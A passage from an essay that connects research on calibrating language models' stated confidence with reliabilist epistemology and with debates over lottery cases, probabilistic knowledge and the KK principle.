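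*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains models directly for discrimination. It asks a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether the model knows the answer. The reward for "Yes" is 2 if the model's answer to the question is right and 0 if it is wrong, while "No" gets 1 either way. Training tries random changes to the model's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that get the most reward. This raised the AUROC of the probability of "Yes" to about 0.75 in three Qwen2.5 models. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 0.601.

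The study doesn't report ECE, and this reward gives no reason to expect calibration. Answering "Yes" earns $2p$ on average and answering "No" earns 1, so the model only has to learn whether *p* is above one half. Its confidences moved towards 0 and 1. Some of the gain in discrimination may reflect better answers, because the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36% to 51%. But the smallest model's accuracy fell slightly, while its type 2 $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.93.

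### New kinds of question

The table compares stated confidence before and after training, on kinds of question that the training didn't include. The last three rows come from the study of confidence priors. The figures for several datasets are averages.

| Model and training | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier term, HotpotQA | 6 other datasets | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
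| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier term, mathematics | 5 other datasets | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 7B, two confidences, mathematics | Trivia | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| | Hard science (GPQA) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 30B, two confidences, mathematics | Trivia | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| | Hard science (GPQA) | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised training only | 8 general datasets | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.657 | 0.612 |
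| Qwen3-8B, Brier term only | 8 general datasets | 0.469 | 0.312 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | 8 general datasets | 0.469 | 0.182 | 0.657 | 0.713 |

Calibration improved in every row, though it often remained poor. Much of the improvement could come from the models becoming less confident overall, which helps any overconfident model on almost any questions. That reduction isn't enough when the new questions are far harder. On SimpleQA, Finlay and colleagues' two models still had ECEs of 0.296 and 0.399 after training.

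Gains in discrimination carried over less consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model became far better calibrated on science questions but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Supervised training alone improved discrimination on mathematics but worsened it on the general datasets. Still, lowering every confidence by a similar amount can't explain the larger gains, such as the rise from 0.597 to 0.857 on trivia, because it would leave the order of the confidences unchanged.

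These AUROCs pool different questions, so they could reflect better recognition of hard questions. There is some evidence that confidence responds to the answer itself. On the new kinds of question, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by 5.0 percentage points from the start to the end of its reasoning when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Another worry is that a model merely recognises familiar topics from its original training. To test this, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment only on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, its accuracy stayed at about 51%, while its type 2 $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. That is well below the 0.93 it reached on trivia, but the model had never practised judging its knowledge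 of these events, and it could not have learned from its original training which answers it would later be taught.

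## Reliabilist accounts of when a degree of confidence is justified

A model that has learned to state 70% confidence when about 70% of its answers are right may still not be justified in being 70% confident. Reliabilists judge a belief by how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. They can't judge a degree of confidence this way because it is neither true nor false.

*Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (Tang, 2016) shows that we can't test whether credences are justified by counting how often the proposition itself turns out to be true, whatever the credence. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, but every day for a month we are only 51% confident of rain. If it happens to rain every day, all our credences would count as justified on this test, although they should have been much higher. The three example predictors would tie, because the test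 depends only on how many of the 100 answers are right, which is 70 for all three.

A workable standard therefore has to take the degree of confidence into account. The obvious candidates are calibration, which corresponds to the calibration term of Murphy's identity, and closeness to the truth, which corresponds to the whole Brier score.

### Goldman's worry

According to *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (Dunn, 2015), Goldman suggested in 1986 that calibration could measure the reliability of credences, as the share of true beliefs does for full beliefs. He dropped the idea almost at once because a thinker who held every opinion with confidence 0.7, much like the constant predictor, would count as perfectly reliable if 70% of those opinions were true.

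In later work Goldman mostly used closeness to the truth, although in 2012 he again showed some support for calibration. The Brier score ranks the two-level predictor (0.17) above the constant one (0.21), as he wanted here.

### Blue jays and cardinals

Dunn argues that the Brier score is the wrong measure of reliability. Suppose a birdwatcher who glimpses a blue patch in a tree becomes 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and is right 95% of the time. A red patch makes the birdwatcher 70% confident that it is a cardinal, and the birdwatcher is right 70% of the time, because berries and other things in trees are also red. A more timid birdwatcher sees the same blue patches but is only 60% confident that they are blue jays.

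| Evidence | Credence | Share true | Brier score | Calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Red patch | 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Blue patch, timid birdwatcher | 0.6 | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

Dunn argues that a lower Brier score does not mean better justification. The timid birdwatcher's credence of 0.6 has a lower Brier score than the credence of 0.7 in a cardinal, but Dunn finds it absurd to call it better justified. Nobody could improve on 0.7 given only a red patch, whereas the timid birdwatcher should be far more confident.

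One could reply that some surroundings don't allow many justified beliefs, as reliabilists already accept. Dunn answers that a credence, unlike a belief, can be set lower when the evidence is weak, so weak evidence needn't prevent it from being justified. Tang similarly argues that someone who sees only the silhouette of a horse can be perfectly justified in an intermediate credence that a horse is there, even though that credence can't have a Brier score of 0.

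I think this is a good objection to using the Brier score to compare different tasks. The birdwatcher scores worse with red patches because they are a poorer guide to birds than blue ones. But the constant and two-level predictors judge the same 100 answers, and the constant predictor scores worse because it uses less information.

### Dunn's appeal to nearby situations

Dunn identifies the reliability of a process with its calibration term alone. He finds the idea in Frank Ramsey, who proposed judging a habit of thought by how closely the degree of belief it produces matches the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth.

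But a process can have a good actual record by luck. Suppose a professor lies to every odd-numbered visitor of the day and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything the professor has told her is true. Her way of forming beliefs is still unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier or later. When assessing reliability, Dunn therefore also counts the credences that a process would produce in nearby situations. These situations vary the surroundings but keep the process the same, along with any regularity that is no accident, such as a law of nature or the professor's habit of alternating.

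His main example has the same numbers as the constant and two-level predictors. A hundred patients each have a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. One process uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 0.7 chance of a broken finger. Another also uses the level of pain. It gives a 0.9 chance to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a broken finger, and a 0.5 chance to the 50 with little pain, of whom 25 do.

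Both processes are perfectly calibrated on these patients. If the overall rate of 70% is an accident of which patients came in, other mixtures of patients are nearby possibilities, and a constant prediction of 0.7 may not match the rate across them. If 70% is also a stable rate, both processes are perfectly reliable. Dunn gives Goldman the same answer. The constant predictor is therefore reliable if the model's base rate is stable, and may be unreliable if the 50–50 split between geography and chemistry was a coincidence.

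Even this may be too generous, because Dunn puts the credences from all nearby situations into a single set, so errors in different situations can cancel. Suppose that nearby sets of 100 questions contain either 20 or 80 on geography, equally often. The model gets 58 right in the first case and 82 in the second, so a constant confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.12 every time. But the model gets 70% of all these questions right, so the constant predictor would still count as perfectly reliable. Requiring calibration within each situation would prevent errors from cancelling across situations, much as group-wise calibration does for subjects.

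Any doctor would still prefer the process that considers pain. Dunn agrees but denies that being preferable makes the process more reliable. He compares a method that yields the conclusion "this finger is broken or jammed" with one that yields "this finger is broken". If each is right 90% of the time, they are equally reliable, although the second conclusion is more useful.

Dunn thinks the doctor is looking for a separate virtue, which the refinement score may measure. He suggests that it resembles what Goldman called "power", the capacity to produce true beliefs about a large share of the questions one wants to answer. The constant predictor would then be reliable but not powerful. Foster and Hart treat this same virtue as the sign of expertise.

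Dunn thinks reliability in his sense is worth having even without power. For example, a juror might want to know whether a witness is justified in being 60% confident that an attacker had brown hair. The witness could be highly justified, but a measure that favoured credences near 0 or 1 would miss this.

### A credence of one half in everything

Some uninformative credences remain calibrated in every nearby situation. Suppose a thinker who has a credence in a proposition always has one in its negation too. Exactly half of these propositions must be true, so a credence of 0.5 in all of them is perfectly calibrated. Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, uses this example to argue that calibration is too easy to achieve to be the goal of credences, citing a 1985 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld.

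The same method works on multiple-choice tests. A model that assigns each of four options a 25% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated over all the options, as long as exactly one option per question is correct. It can do this without using the questions or any information about its own success rate.

Dunn accepts that a credence of 0.5 in everything is perfectly reliable in this case, and compares it to believing only trivial truths. Someone who sees a tiger running towards them and concludes only that there either is or isn't a tiger is reliable but has some other problem. The credence of 0.5 has the worst possible refinement score, 0.25. Dunn also points out that his account gives a thinker no reason to switch to 0.5 in everything. Someone who has credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and reasonably expects 80% and 20% of those propositions to be true, expects to be just as well calibrated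 without switching.

Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, give calibration a more limited role. They start from another remark of Ramsey's, that if someone has the same degree of belief that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree of belief for them to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. They turn this into a test for measures of accuracy. Among credence functions that give every proposition the same credence, a measure must rank as best the one whose credence equals the proportion of those propositions that are true.

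They prove that a continuous measure summing the accuracy of each credence passes this test exactly when it is strictly proper. The absolute difference between credence and truth, which is not proper, fails it. A strictly proper measure makes 0.7 the best constant confidence, but this doesn't show that the confidence should be constant.

### Evidence that the thinker ignores

Tang objects to calibration with the example of a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in a city and announces a 20% chance of rain every day without looking at the latest weather data. If the climate is stable, the forecaster is also calibrated in nearby situations, so Dunn's reply to Goldman doesn't answer this objection.

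Tang grants that a forecast of 20% may have been justified before the data arrived, and that it is still better than, say, 10%. But new evidence can remove a forecaster's justification, so if the data point strongly to rain, the forecaster is no longer justified in saying 20%. Dunn comes close to agreeing. He discusses a doctor who could use either of two processes to diagnose broken fingers, and finds it plausible that the doctor would be more justified in relying on the one that considers pain, since it uses all the evidence the other uses and more.

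Tang's own account ties each credence to its ground, such as a visual experience or a memory. A credence of *x* in a proposition is justified if it meets two conditions:

1. The credence rests on a ground *g*, and the probability that the proposition is true, given that the credence rests on *g*, is approximately *x*.
2. The thinker has no more inclusive ground for which this probability is not approximately *x*.

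The probability here is how often such propositions would be true over many hypothetical cases. This allows a credence of 0.5 in heads even if there is only ever one coin toss. The second condition covers cases where someone ignores evidence they have. If I seem to see an elephant but remember taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations, I shouldn't be confident that an elephant is there, even if such experiences are usually accurate.

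Whether the constant predictor's confidence of 0.7 is justified depends on what other grounds the model has. It is justified if the model can register only that it is answering a question. If the model also registers the subject, 0.7 is unjustified for all 100 answers, because the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for chemistry. The two-level predictor's confidence is justified unless the model has still more information.

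The overconfident predictor gives 0.99 to its 70 right answers and 0.95 to its 30 wrong ones, so something must lead it to treat them differently. If that is the ground for its credences, the probability of being right is 1 given the ground for 0.99 and 0 given the ground for 0.95. The credences of 0.99 are then justified, at least approximately, and those of 0.95 are not. Dunn's measure, by contrast, gives the whole process a single calibration error of 0.271.

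### Why calibration would be worth having

Pettigrew separates two kinds of justification that Tang's account combines. Philosophers call a credence *doxastically* justified if it fits the ground it is based on, and *propositionally* justified if it fits all the information the thinker has. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but bases their credence that it is white only on its number. Their credence of 0.5 is doxastically but not propositionally justified.

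Pettigrew thinks Tang's second condition can also treat like cases differently. A friend looks at a fair die and tells Ann, in separate remarks, that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. The friend tells Ben only that it is 2 or 3. Both are 50% confident that the number is even, because the die is fair. But Ann also has the ground that the number is below 4, and given that ground alone, the chance of an even number is one third. Tang's account therefore counts Ben's credence as justified and Ann's as unjustified, although they have the same total information.

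Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts pick out the same credences once we separate the two kinds of justification. The argument depends on defining a process by the ground it uses and the credence it produces. A process that always gives a credence of 0.7 on a certain ground is then calibrated if the proposition is true in 70% of the nearby cases with that ground, which is also Tang's first condition.

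But neither account explains why anyone should want such a credence. A credence could instead match many other numbers, such as the share of people with the same ground who believe the proposition. Pettigrew calls this the Connection Problem. He answers that accuracy is what makes a credence valuable, and that a credence is justified if no other credence has a noticeably higher expected accuracy on the same ground. For any continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy, the credence with the highest expected accuracy is the probability of the proposition given that ground.

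This also explains the problem in the bird example. The squared distance between credence and probability, called the calibration error, is the only part of the expected Brier score that depends on the credence, so we should judge a credence only by that part. The timid birdwatcher could reduce this error from 0.1225 to 0, but for the birdwatcher who is 70% confident of a cardinal it is already 0. The Brier score can therefore explain why calibration matters without comparing credences about blue jays with credences about cardinals.

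Pettigrew applies the same method to full belief. If a true belief is worth *R*, a false one costs *W*, and suspending judgement is worth 0, belief is better than suspending judgement when the probability is above

$$\frac{W}{R+W}.$$

With *R* = 1 and *W* = *c*, this is the threshold for answering a question instead of abstaining. If the penalty for a false belief is 4, a model whose confidence is based only on its base rate should suspend judgement on all 100 answers, but one whose confidence also takes each question's subject into account would be justified in believing its geography answers.

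### The best a thinker can achieve

Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, also starts from accuracy, but sets a standard that depends on what the thinker can achieve. He first considers a prior, a credence held before getting any evidence. Its reliability is its average accuracy over a set *D* of relevantly similar situations:

$$R(c,p,D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w \in D} A(c,w,p).$$

Here $A(c,w,p)$ is the accuracy of credence *c* in proposition *p* in situation *w*, which we can measure as 1 minus the Brier score. If it rains in half of the similar situations, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.59 on average and a credence of 0.2 scores 0.66. The best credence is 0.5, which scores 0.75.

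In general, the best prior equals the share of similar situations in which the proposition is true. Beddor suggests that a credence is reliable enough if it reaches the highest score the thinker can achieve on that topic. An intermediate credence can therefore be justified when the thinker can't achieve a higher score, which avoids Dunn's objection about the cardinal.

Beddor judges a thinker's response to evidence separately, by the average accuracy of the credences it produces. Suppose looking out the window reveals the weather correctly 90% of the time. Someone who looks and adopts a credence of 0.9 or 0.1 has an average accuracy of 0.91, while someone who looks but stays at 0.5 averages only 0.75. Similarly, a constant predictor that detects the subject but still assigns 0.7 scores 0.79, while the two-level predictor scores 0.83. The constant predictor's confidence is unjustified if the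 model could have used the subject.

It is hard to say what a thinker could have done. Beddor excludes omniscience by requiring a process to produce the same credences whenever the thinker learns the same thing. He also allows for limits of memory and computation, so a credence can be justified without being ideal.

Tang considered a similar standard and thought it made justification too easy. Suppose someone knows that *p* implies *q* and that *q* is false, but can't work out that *p* must be false. A low credence that *p* is false may be the best they can manage, but it doesn't seem fully justified.

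### Does the model have better information?

A model's confidence can be calibrated but nearly constant because the model has no better information, like the birdwatcher who sees a red patch, or because it doesn't use the information it has, like the forecaster who ignores the weather data. The table shows how the accounts would treat the constant predictor, assuming that the base rate is stable and that the predictor's confidence rests on it. The table separates registering the subject of a question from being able to use the subject when stating confidence.

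| Account | Doesn't register the subject | Registers it but can't use it | Registers it and could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Tang | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Pettigrew, ground used | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Pettigrew, all information | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Beddor | Justified | Possibly justified | Unjustified |

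Some language models appear to have information that their stated confidence does not reflect. Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, and Hedna and colleagues tested a small Llama model. Both models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as chance, and it was also poorly calibrated. The first model's token probabilities and the second's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

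Information in a model's activations may not count as information the model has. A researcher may be able to train a probe to predict correctness from the activations even if the model can't use the relevant pattern, just as the light reaching a person's eye carries information that the person never notices. Token probabilities are a more plausible ground for confidence because they help determine what the model writes. P(True) is more plausible still, since the model produces it in response to a question about its answer.

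On Goldman's early account, as Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a belief's justification is defeated, or lost, if the thinker could also have used another reliable process that would have made them give up the belief. Goldman had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has, not gathering more. A model's assessment of its own answer seems close to recalling evidence, while sampling ten further answers seems more like gathering it.

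But Beddor argues that having another process available isn't enough to make a belief unjustified. Suppose Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, who was a sceptic in 1975, would advise. If Harry had thought about Unger's advice, he would have stopped believing that there was a tree. He is still justified in believing it, because he had no good reason to think about Unger's advice. Unlike Harry, a model that has to state its confidence has a reason to use any good evidence it has about whether its answer is right.

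### Which process and which cases?

The generality problem affects all these verdicts, because they depend on how we describe the process and which cases we count. Suppose 10 of the 50 geography questions ask for capital cities, and the model gets only 6 of these right. A confidence of 0.9 then fits the process of answering geography questions but is far too high for the process of naming capitals.

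One response is to rely on ordinary ways of describing how people form beliefs. Beddor reports an experiment by Jönsson in which people watched clips from crime dramas and explained how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. It is less clear that people would agree on how to describe what happens inside a language model.

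Another response is to look at the mechanism that produced the credence. Tang takes this idea from William Alston and applies it to Ida, who becomes 90% confident that Darwin was born in 1809 when her biology teacher says so. If the mechanism responds to this teacher's statements about Darwin at any vocal pitch, the relevant cases include all such statements, whatever their pitch, but not statements by Ida's father.

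This approach may work better for language models than for people, because researchers can change a question or a model's activations and see whether the model's confidence changes. The constant predictor has the same confidence for every question, so its process covers all questions. The two-level predictor's confidence depends only on the subject, so it has one process for geography and another for chemistry. A real model's confidence may depend slightly on hundreds of features, and its process could then be so specific that it covers hardly any other cases.

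Even a complete description of the mechanism wouldn't determine which questions to count when judging its reliability. The nearly constant predictor that Finlay and colleagues trained was well calibrated on mathematics problems like those in its training, but not on SimpleQA. On Dunn's account, its reliability depends on whether questions like those in SimpleQA are a nearby possibility. Beddor leaves open whether similar situations are nearby ones or ones in which conditions are normal for the thinker's faculties. For a language model, normal conditions might mean being asked the questions its developers intended it to answer, or the questions its users actually ask.

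We also have to decide whether to count only cases involving the same proposition. If we do, Ida should be certain that Darwin was born in 1809, because that is true in every nearby situation. Tang therefore also counts other things the teacher says about Darwin. The same problem arises for most factual and mathematical questions put to language models. The truth of a particular answer usually doesn't vary between nearby situations, so if we count only cases involving that answer, no intermediate confidence in it can be justified. That would rule out both the constant and the two-level predictor.

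Counting similar propositions avoids this, but then we need to know which propositions are similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), philosophers who treat calibration as a goal might group two coin tosses together but not a coin toss and a die roll. They treat the grouping as part of the thinker's own epistemic state, subject to some rational constraints, rather than claiming that there is one correct grouping.

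A model that groups all its questions together could then be calibrated with a confidence of 0.7 in every answer, but a model that separates geography from chemistry would be miscalibrated on both subjects with the same confidence. The less a model distinguishes between its questions, the easier it would be for its confidence to be justified.

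## From justified confidence to knowing that one knows

If calibrated confidence can be justified, there seems to be a short route from calibration to second-order knowledge:

1. The model's confidence in its own answers is calibrated.
2. A calibrated process is reliable.
3. A credence that comes from a reliable process is justified.
4. If a model has a justified high credence that its answer is right, and the answer is right, then it knows that the answer is right.
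5. If a model knows that its answer is right, then it knows that it knows the answer.

Dunn defends a version of the second step, and Tang and Pettigrew accept something like the third under further conditions. Let us grant both for now, and also that the model has beliefs. Take a model that gets 99% of its answers right, gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 and has no better information about any of them. By this argument, for 99 answers in every 100, it knows that it knows the answer. Yet it is just as confident in the hundredth, which is wrong.

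### Lottery tickets and widgets

Suppose a lottery sells 1,000 tickets and has one winner. A ticket holder can be 99.9% confident of losing, and that confidence seems justified. But most philosophers agree that the holder doesn't know before the draw that the ticket will lose, even if it does. If so, justified high confidence in something true isn't always knowledge.

*Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler, 2005) describes a case closer to the model's. Exactly one in every thousand widgets from a factory is defective. Smith stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget with a detector and has a 0.3% chance of misjudging it, whether it is sound or defective. Smith makes fewer mistakes, but Adler thinks that only Jones can know that a particular widget is sound. If Smith said outright that a widget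 was sound, his manager could fairly correct him by saying that he is only almost sure.

The model that always states 0.99 is in Smith's position. Adler contrasts Smith's fixed error rate with Jones's fallibility. Smith's method guarantees one mistake per thousand widgets, whereas Jones might get a whole batch right, and her occasional mistakes happen when something interferes with a good method.

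The guarantee of a mistake can't be essential, though. If each lottery ticket had its own independent chance of winning, there might be no winner at all, but a ticket holder still wouldn't seem to know that their ticket would lose. A more plausible explanation is that Smith's judgement doesn't depend on anything about the widget in front of him.

### Reliabilist replies

In *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, Comesaña argues that lotteries are no special problem for reliabilists. Philosophers usually say that the ticket holder is justified in believing that the ticket will lose, doesn't know it, and isn't in a Gettier case, where a justified belief is true only by luck. In Fierro and colleagues' example of a Gettier case, John mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one he can't see. If all three verdicts about the ticket holder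 are correct, knowledge is more than justified true belief without Gettier-style luck, whatever theory of justification we accept.

This reply protects reliabilism about justification, but it doesn't help the argument about the model, which works only if justified credence is enough for knowledge. Gettier cases are also a problem for that step. A model might make two calculation mistakes that cancel out. Its high confidence could be justified and its answer right, but it wouldn't know the answer.

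Comesaña also disputes that Smith is more reliable than Jones. The 0.3% is the chance that Jones misjudges a widget of either kind. To assess her belief that a widget is sound, we need the probability that it is sound given that the detector reads "OK":

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.997}{0.999 \times 0.997 + 0.001 \times 0.003} = 0.999997.$$

This is higher than Smith's 0.999. Jones's overall record is worse only because about three quarters of the widgets she calls defective are sound. Adler had calculated the same figure, but for a third inspector, Brown, who deliberately combines the test result with the known defect rate. Comesaña thinks Jones doesn't need to do this calculation, because for a reliabilist the actual probabilities matter, not her opinion of them.

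The same thing can happen with a model's answers. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 answers are right, and a checker misjudges 3% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones. The checker is correct 97% of the time, less than the 99% it would get by calling every answer right. But it accepts 9,603 right answers and only 3 wrong ones, so an answer it accepts is 99.97% likely to be right.

This makes Jones better justified than Smith, but it may still leave Smith justified. For those who think he isn't, Comesaña suggests measuring reliability by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a belief's ground is if the belief is true and if it is false:

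$$\frac{P(\text{ground} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{ground} \mid \text{false})}.$$

Smith's ground is that the widget comes from this factory. That is equally probable whether the widget is sound or defective, so his ratio is 1. Jones's ratio is 0.997/0.003, or about 332.

This measure depends on discrimination, as the example predictors show. The constant predictor's ratio is 1, because it gives 0.7 to every answer, right or wrong. The two-level predictor gives 0.9 to 45 of the 70 right answers and 5 of the 30 wrong ones, so its ratio at that level is about 3.9. If every confidence level has a ratio of 1, the predictor's AUROC is 0.5 and its resolution is 0. So a reliabilist who uses this measure to rule out Smith can no longer say that a calibrated process is always reliable.

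Another reply is that the ticket holder can know the ticket will lose. Adler attributes this view to Stewart Cohen, who thinks we withhold the word "know" because mentioning the odds reminds us of the role of chance. On this view, if nobody had mentioned the odds, Smith could know that a widget was sound. Adler objects that we can't know a ticket will lose in any context, however low the standards. Even if Cohen is right, his view is little help for a model that attaches "99%" to every answer, because the odds come up each time.

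### Could the confidence itself be knowledge?

So far we have asked whether high confidence can give the model knowledge that its answer is right. Moss (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, argues that a credence can itself be knowledge. For example, someone can know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left (the example is from Easwaran's 2018 review of the book, also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*). On Moss's view, the content of such knowledge is a set of probability assignments, here those that make "left" more probable than "right". A person believes this content if their own probabilities belong to the set.

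The model that always states 0.99 might therefore know that its answer is 99% likely to be right, which is not the same as knowing that the answer is right. On Moss's account, strictly speaking, the model would know the answer is right only if its probabilities left no possibility of error. Moss treats everyday claims to know things as loose speech, like saying that a meeting starts at three when it starts a few seconds later.

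It is also unclear whether the model knows something about this particular answer or only about its own record. One could know that 99% of a model's answers are right without having considered any particular answer. Moss discusses when such statistics give knowledge of an individual case. If 90% of the birds that make a certain sound are yellow, we may be able to know that a bird making it is yellow, but if 90% of the people at a rodeo stole their seats, we can't know on that basis that a particular spectator did.

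According to Easwaran, Moss explains the difference by the possibilities we have to consider in each context. Morality and law require us to consider that a person may differ from the group. In the talk *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof* (2018), Moss argued that even the lower standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, requires a credence above 0.5 that the defendant is liable, and requires that credence to be knowledge.

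If we extend this to models, what a model knows when it gives every answer the same confidence may depend on why we are asking. In a casual quiz, it may know that a particular answer is probably right. But a patient asking about the dose of a drug needs to consider whether this question is unlike the others, and a model with constant confidence has no information about that. For the patient's purposes, the model would know only how often it has been right.

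The wrong answers, which get the same confidence, raise a further difficulty. Normally only truths can be known, and Easwaran considers this requirement the biggest worry about probabilistic knowledge. If the restaurant is actually to the right, it is hard to see what could make "it is probably to the left" true. Moss responds with a form of expressivism, on which calling something probable expresses confidence instead of describing an objective probability. Presumably, then, someone who had seen that the model's answer was wrong could not say the model knew the answer was probably right, but someone who hadn't could.

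### Right answers that the model doesn't know

A model can know that its answer is right without knowing that it knew the answer. Suppose a quiz contestant guesses and the host says "Correct". The contestant now knows that the answer was right, but also that it was a guess.

Predicting correctness is therefore different from predicting knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses at random on the other 40, getting 10 of them right. Its base rate is 0.7, but only 60 of the 70 right answers are knowledge. Compare two predictors:

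| Predictor | 60 known answers | 10 lucky guesses | 30 wrong guesses | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts correctness perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separates knowledge from guesses | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.929 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has the best possible scores, but if we read its confidence as the chance that the model knows the answer, it is completely wrong about the ten lucky guesses. The second gets worse scores because it identifies exactly which answers the model knows.

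A model can't normally foresee which of its random guesses will succeed, so in practice the second predictor may be the best available. But some guesses succeed because they exploit a pattern in the test. If test writers tend to make the right option the longest, a model that picks the longest option might be right 80% of the time. It could state a confidence of 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated on subjects it knows nothing about. A reliabilist who required only a high success rate would have to call these answers knowledge if the trick worked often enough.

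Fierro and colleagues point out that much research on language models ignores this distinction. Researchers commonly credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Several of the philosophical definitions that Fierro and colleagues discuss exclude lucky guesses. Crispin Sartwell's does so because a guess isn't a belief, and Robert Nozick's because it isn't justified. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for different mechanisms of recall and guessing. They also mention Biran and colleagues, who left out facts that a model could predict without critical parts of the input.

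### Knowing without being able to tell

Suppose the model in this example knows 60 of the answers but is equally confident in all 100. The KK principle claims that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. If the principle is true and the model was in no position to recognise any of the 60 answers as knowledge, then it did not know them after all. If the principle is false, the model could know all 60 without knowing that it does.

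Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, describes an examinee who answers questions on English history correctly while believing that he is guessing. In fact he learned the answers in lessons he has completely forgotten. All his evidence may suggest that he has never studied the subject, yet arguably he knows the answers. A language model that reliably retrieves a fact but gives it low confidence would be in a similar position. Some philosophers would deny that the examinee knows the answers, so Williamson offers a second case that doesn't rely on the claim that he does.

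Imagine a clock with one hand and no markings, which we can read from a distance only to within five minutes. If the hand points to exactly 4:00, we know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. If it points to 4:01, we know only that the time is between 3:56 and 4:06. Every other position also leaves open some time outside the first range, so we know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it is exactly 4:00.

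But we can't tell that it is exactly 4:00. If the hand moves in steps of a minute, 11 positions are compatible with what we know, and only at one of them do we know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. If all 11 are equally likely, the probability on our evidence that we know this is 1/11. With steps of a second, there are 601 positions and the probability is 1/601. In general, if we can't rule out the nearest *h* positions on either side, it is

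$$\frac{1}{2h+1},$$

which we can make as small as we like by using smaller steps. We then know something although it is almost certain, on our own evidence, that we don't know it. A stricter standard for knowledge wouldn't avoid this result, because it would only widen the range of positions we can't rule out.

Williamson's case depends on how we model errors in observation. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, a reply to his argument, objects that he needs non-standard assumptions about these errors. But if Williamson is right, a model could know an answer even when a well-justified estimate of the probability that it knows is close to 0.

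The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument against the KK principle. A teacher announces a surprise exam for next term. The pupils reason that it can't be on the last day, because they would expect it the evening before. They then rule out the second-to-last day in the same way, and so on through the term. The second step works only if they know that the first one does, the third only if they know that they know this, and each later step needs one more level of knowledge. If the KK principle were true, they could have as many levels as they needed. But the teacher can still surprise them, and a natural explanation is that they don't have enough levels of knowledge to complete the argument.

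### Defences of the KK principle

This explanation assumes that each further level of knowledge requires a stronger position than the one before. Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that this is a mistake. Suppose we count 350 people in a lecture room. The count happens to be exactly right, but we could easily have been off by five. On a model like Williamson's, we know that there are between 345 and 355 people, but the most we know that we know is that there are between 340 and 360.

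A trustworthy oracle then tells us that we did not miscount by one to five. That leaves only 350 of the numbers from 345 to 355, so we know that there are exactly 350 people. The oracle has also ruled out the nearby miscounts that kept us from knowing that we know, so we can now know that there are at most 355 people, know that we know it, and so on for any number of levels. But the oracle gave us no evidence that there are at most 355, since it would have said the same if there had been 356. A fire-safety officer enforcing a limit of 355 would have as much reason to recount as before.

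Salow turns this into an argument for the KK principle. Some philosophers hold that if we should do something only when a condition is met, we should also do it only when we know that the condition is met. Applying this rule repeatedly requires ever more levels of knowledge. If the KK principle fails, someone with more levels meets more of these requirements and should be better off, which the lecture-room case contradicts. If the principle holds, anyone who has the first level can have the rest, so the problem doesn't arise. The argument depends on the rule, which one could reject instead of accepting the KK principle.

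In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow explain how knowing something could put us in a position to know that we know it. They consider the rule "if *p*, believe that you know that *p*". Someone packing for a holiday and wondering whether to take an address book for sending postcards might recall where each friend lives and conclude that they know the addresses. They reach this conclusion about their own knowledge by thinking about their friends' homes. The conclusion is true whenever someone applies the rule to something they know.

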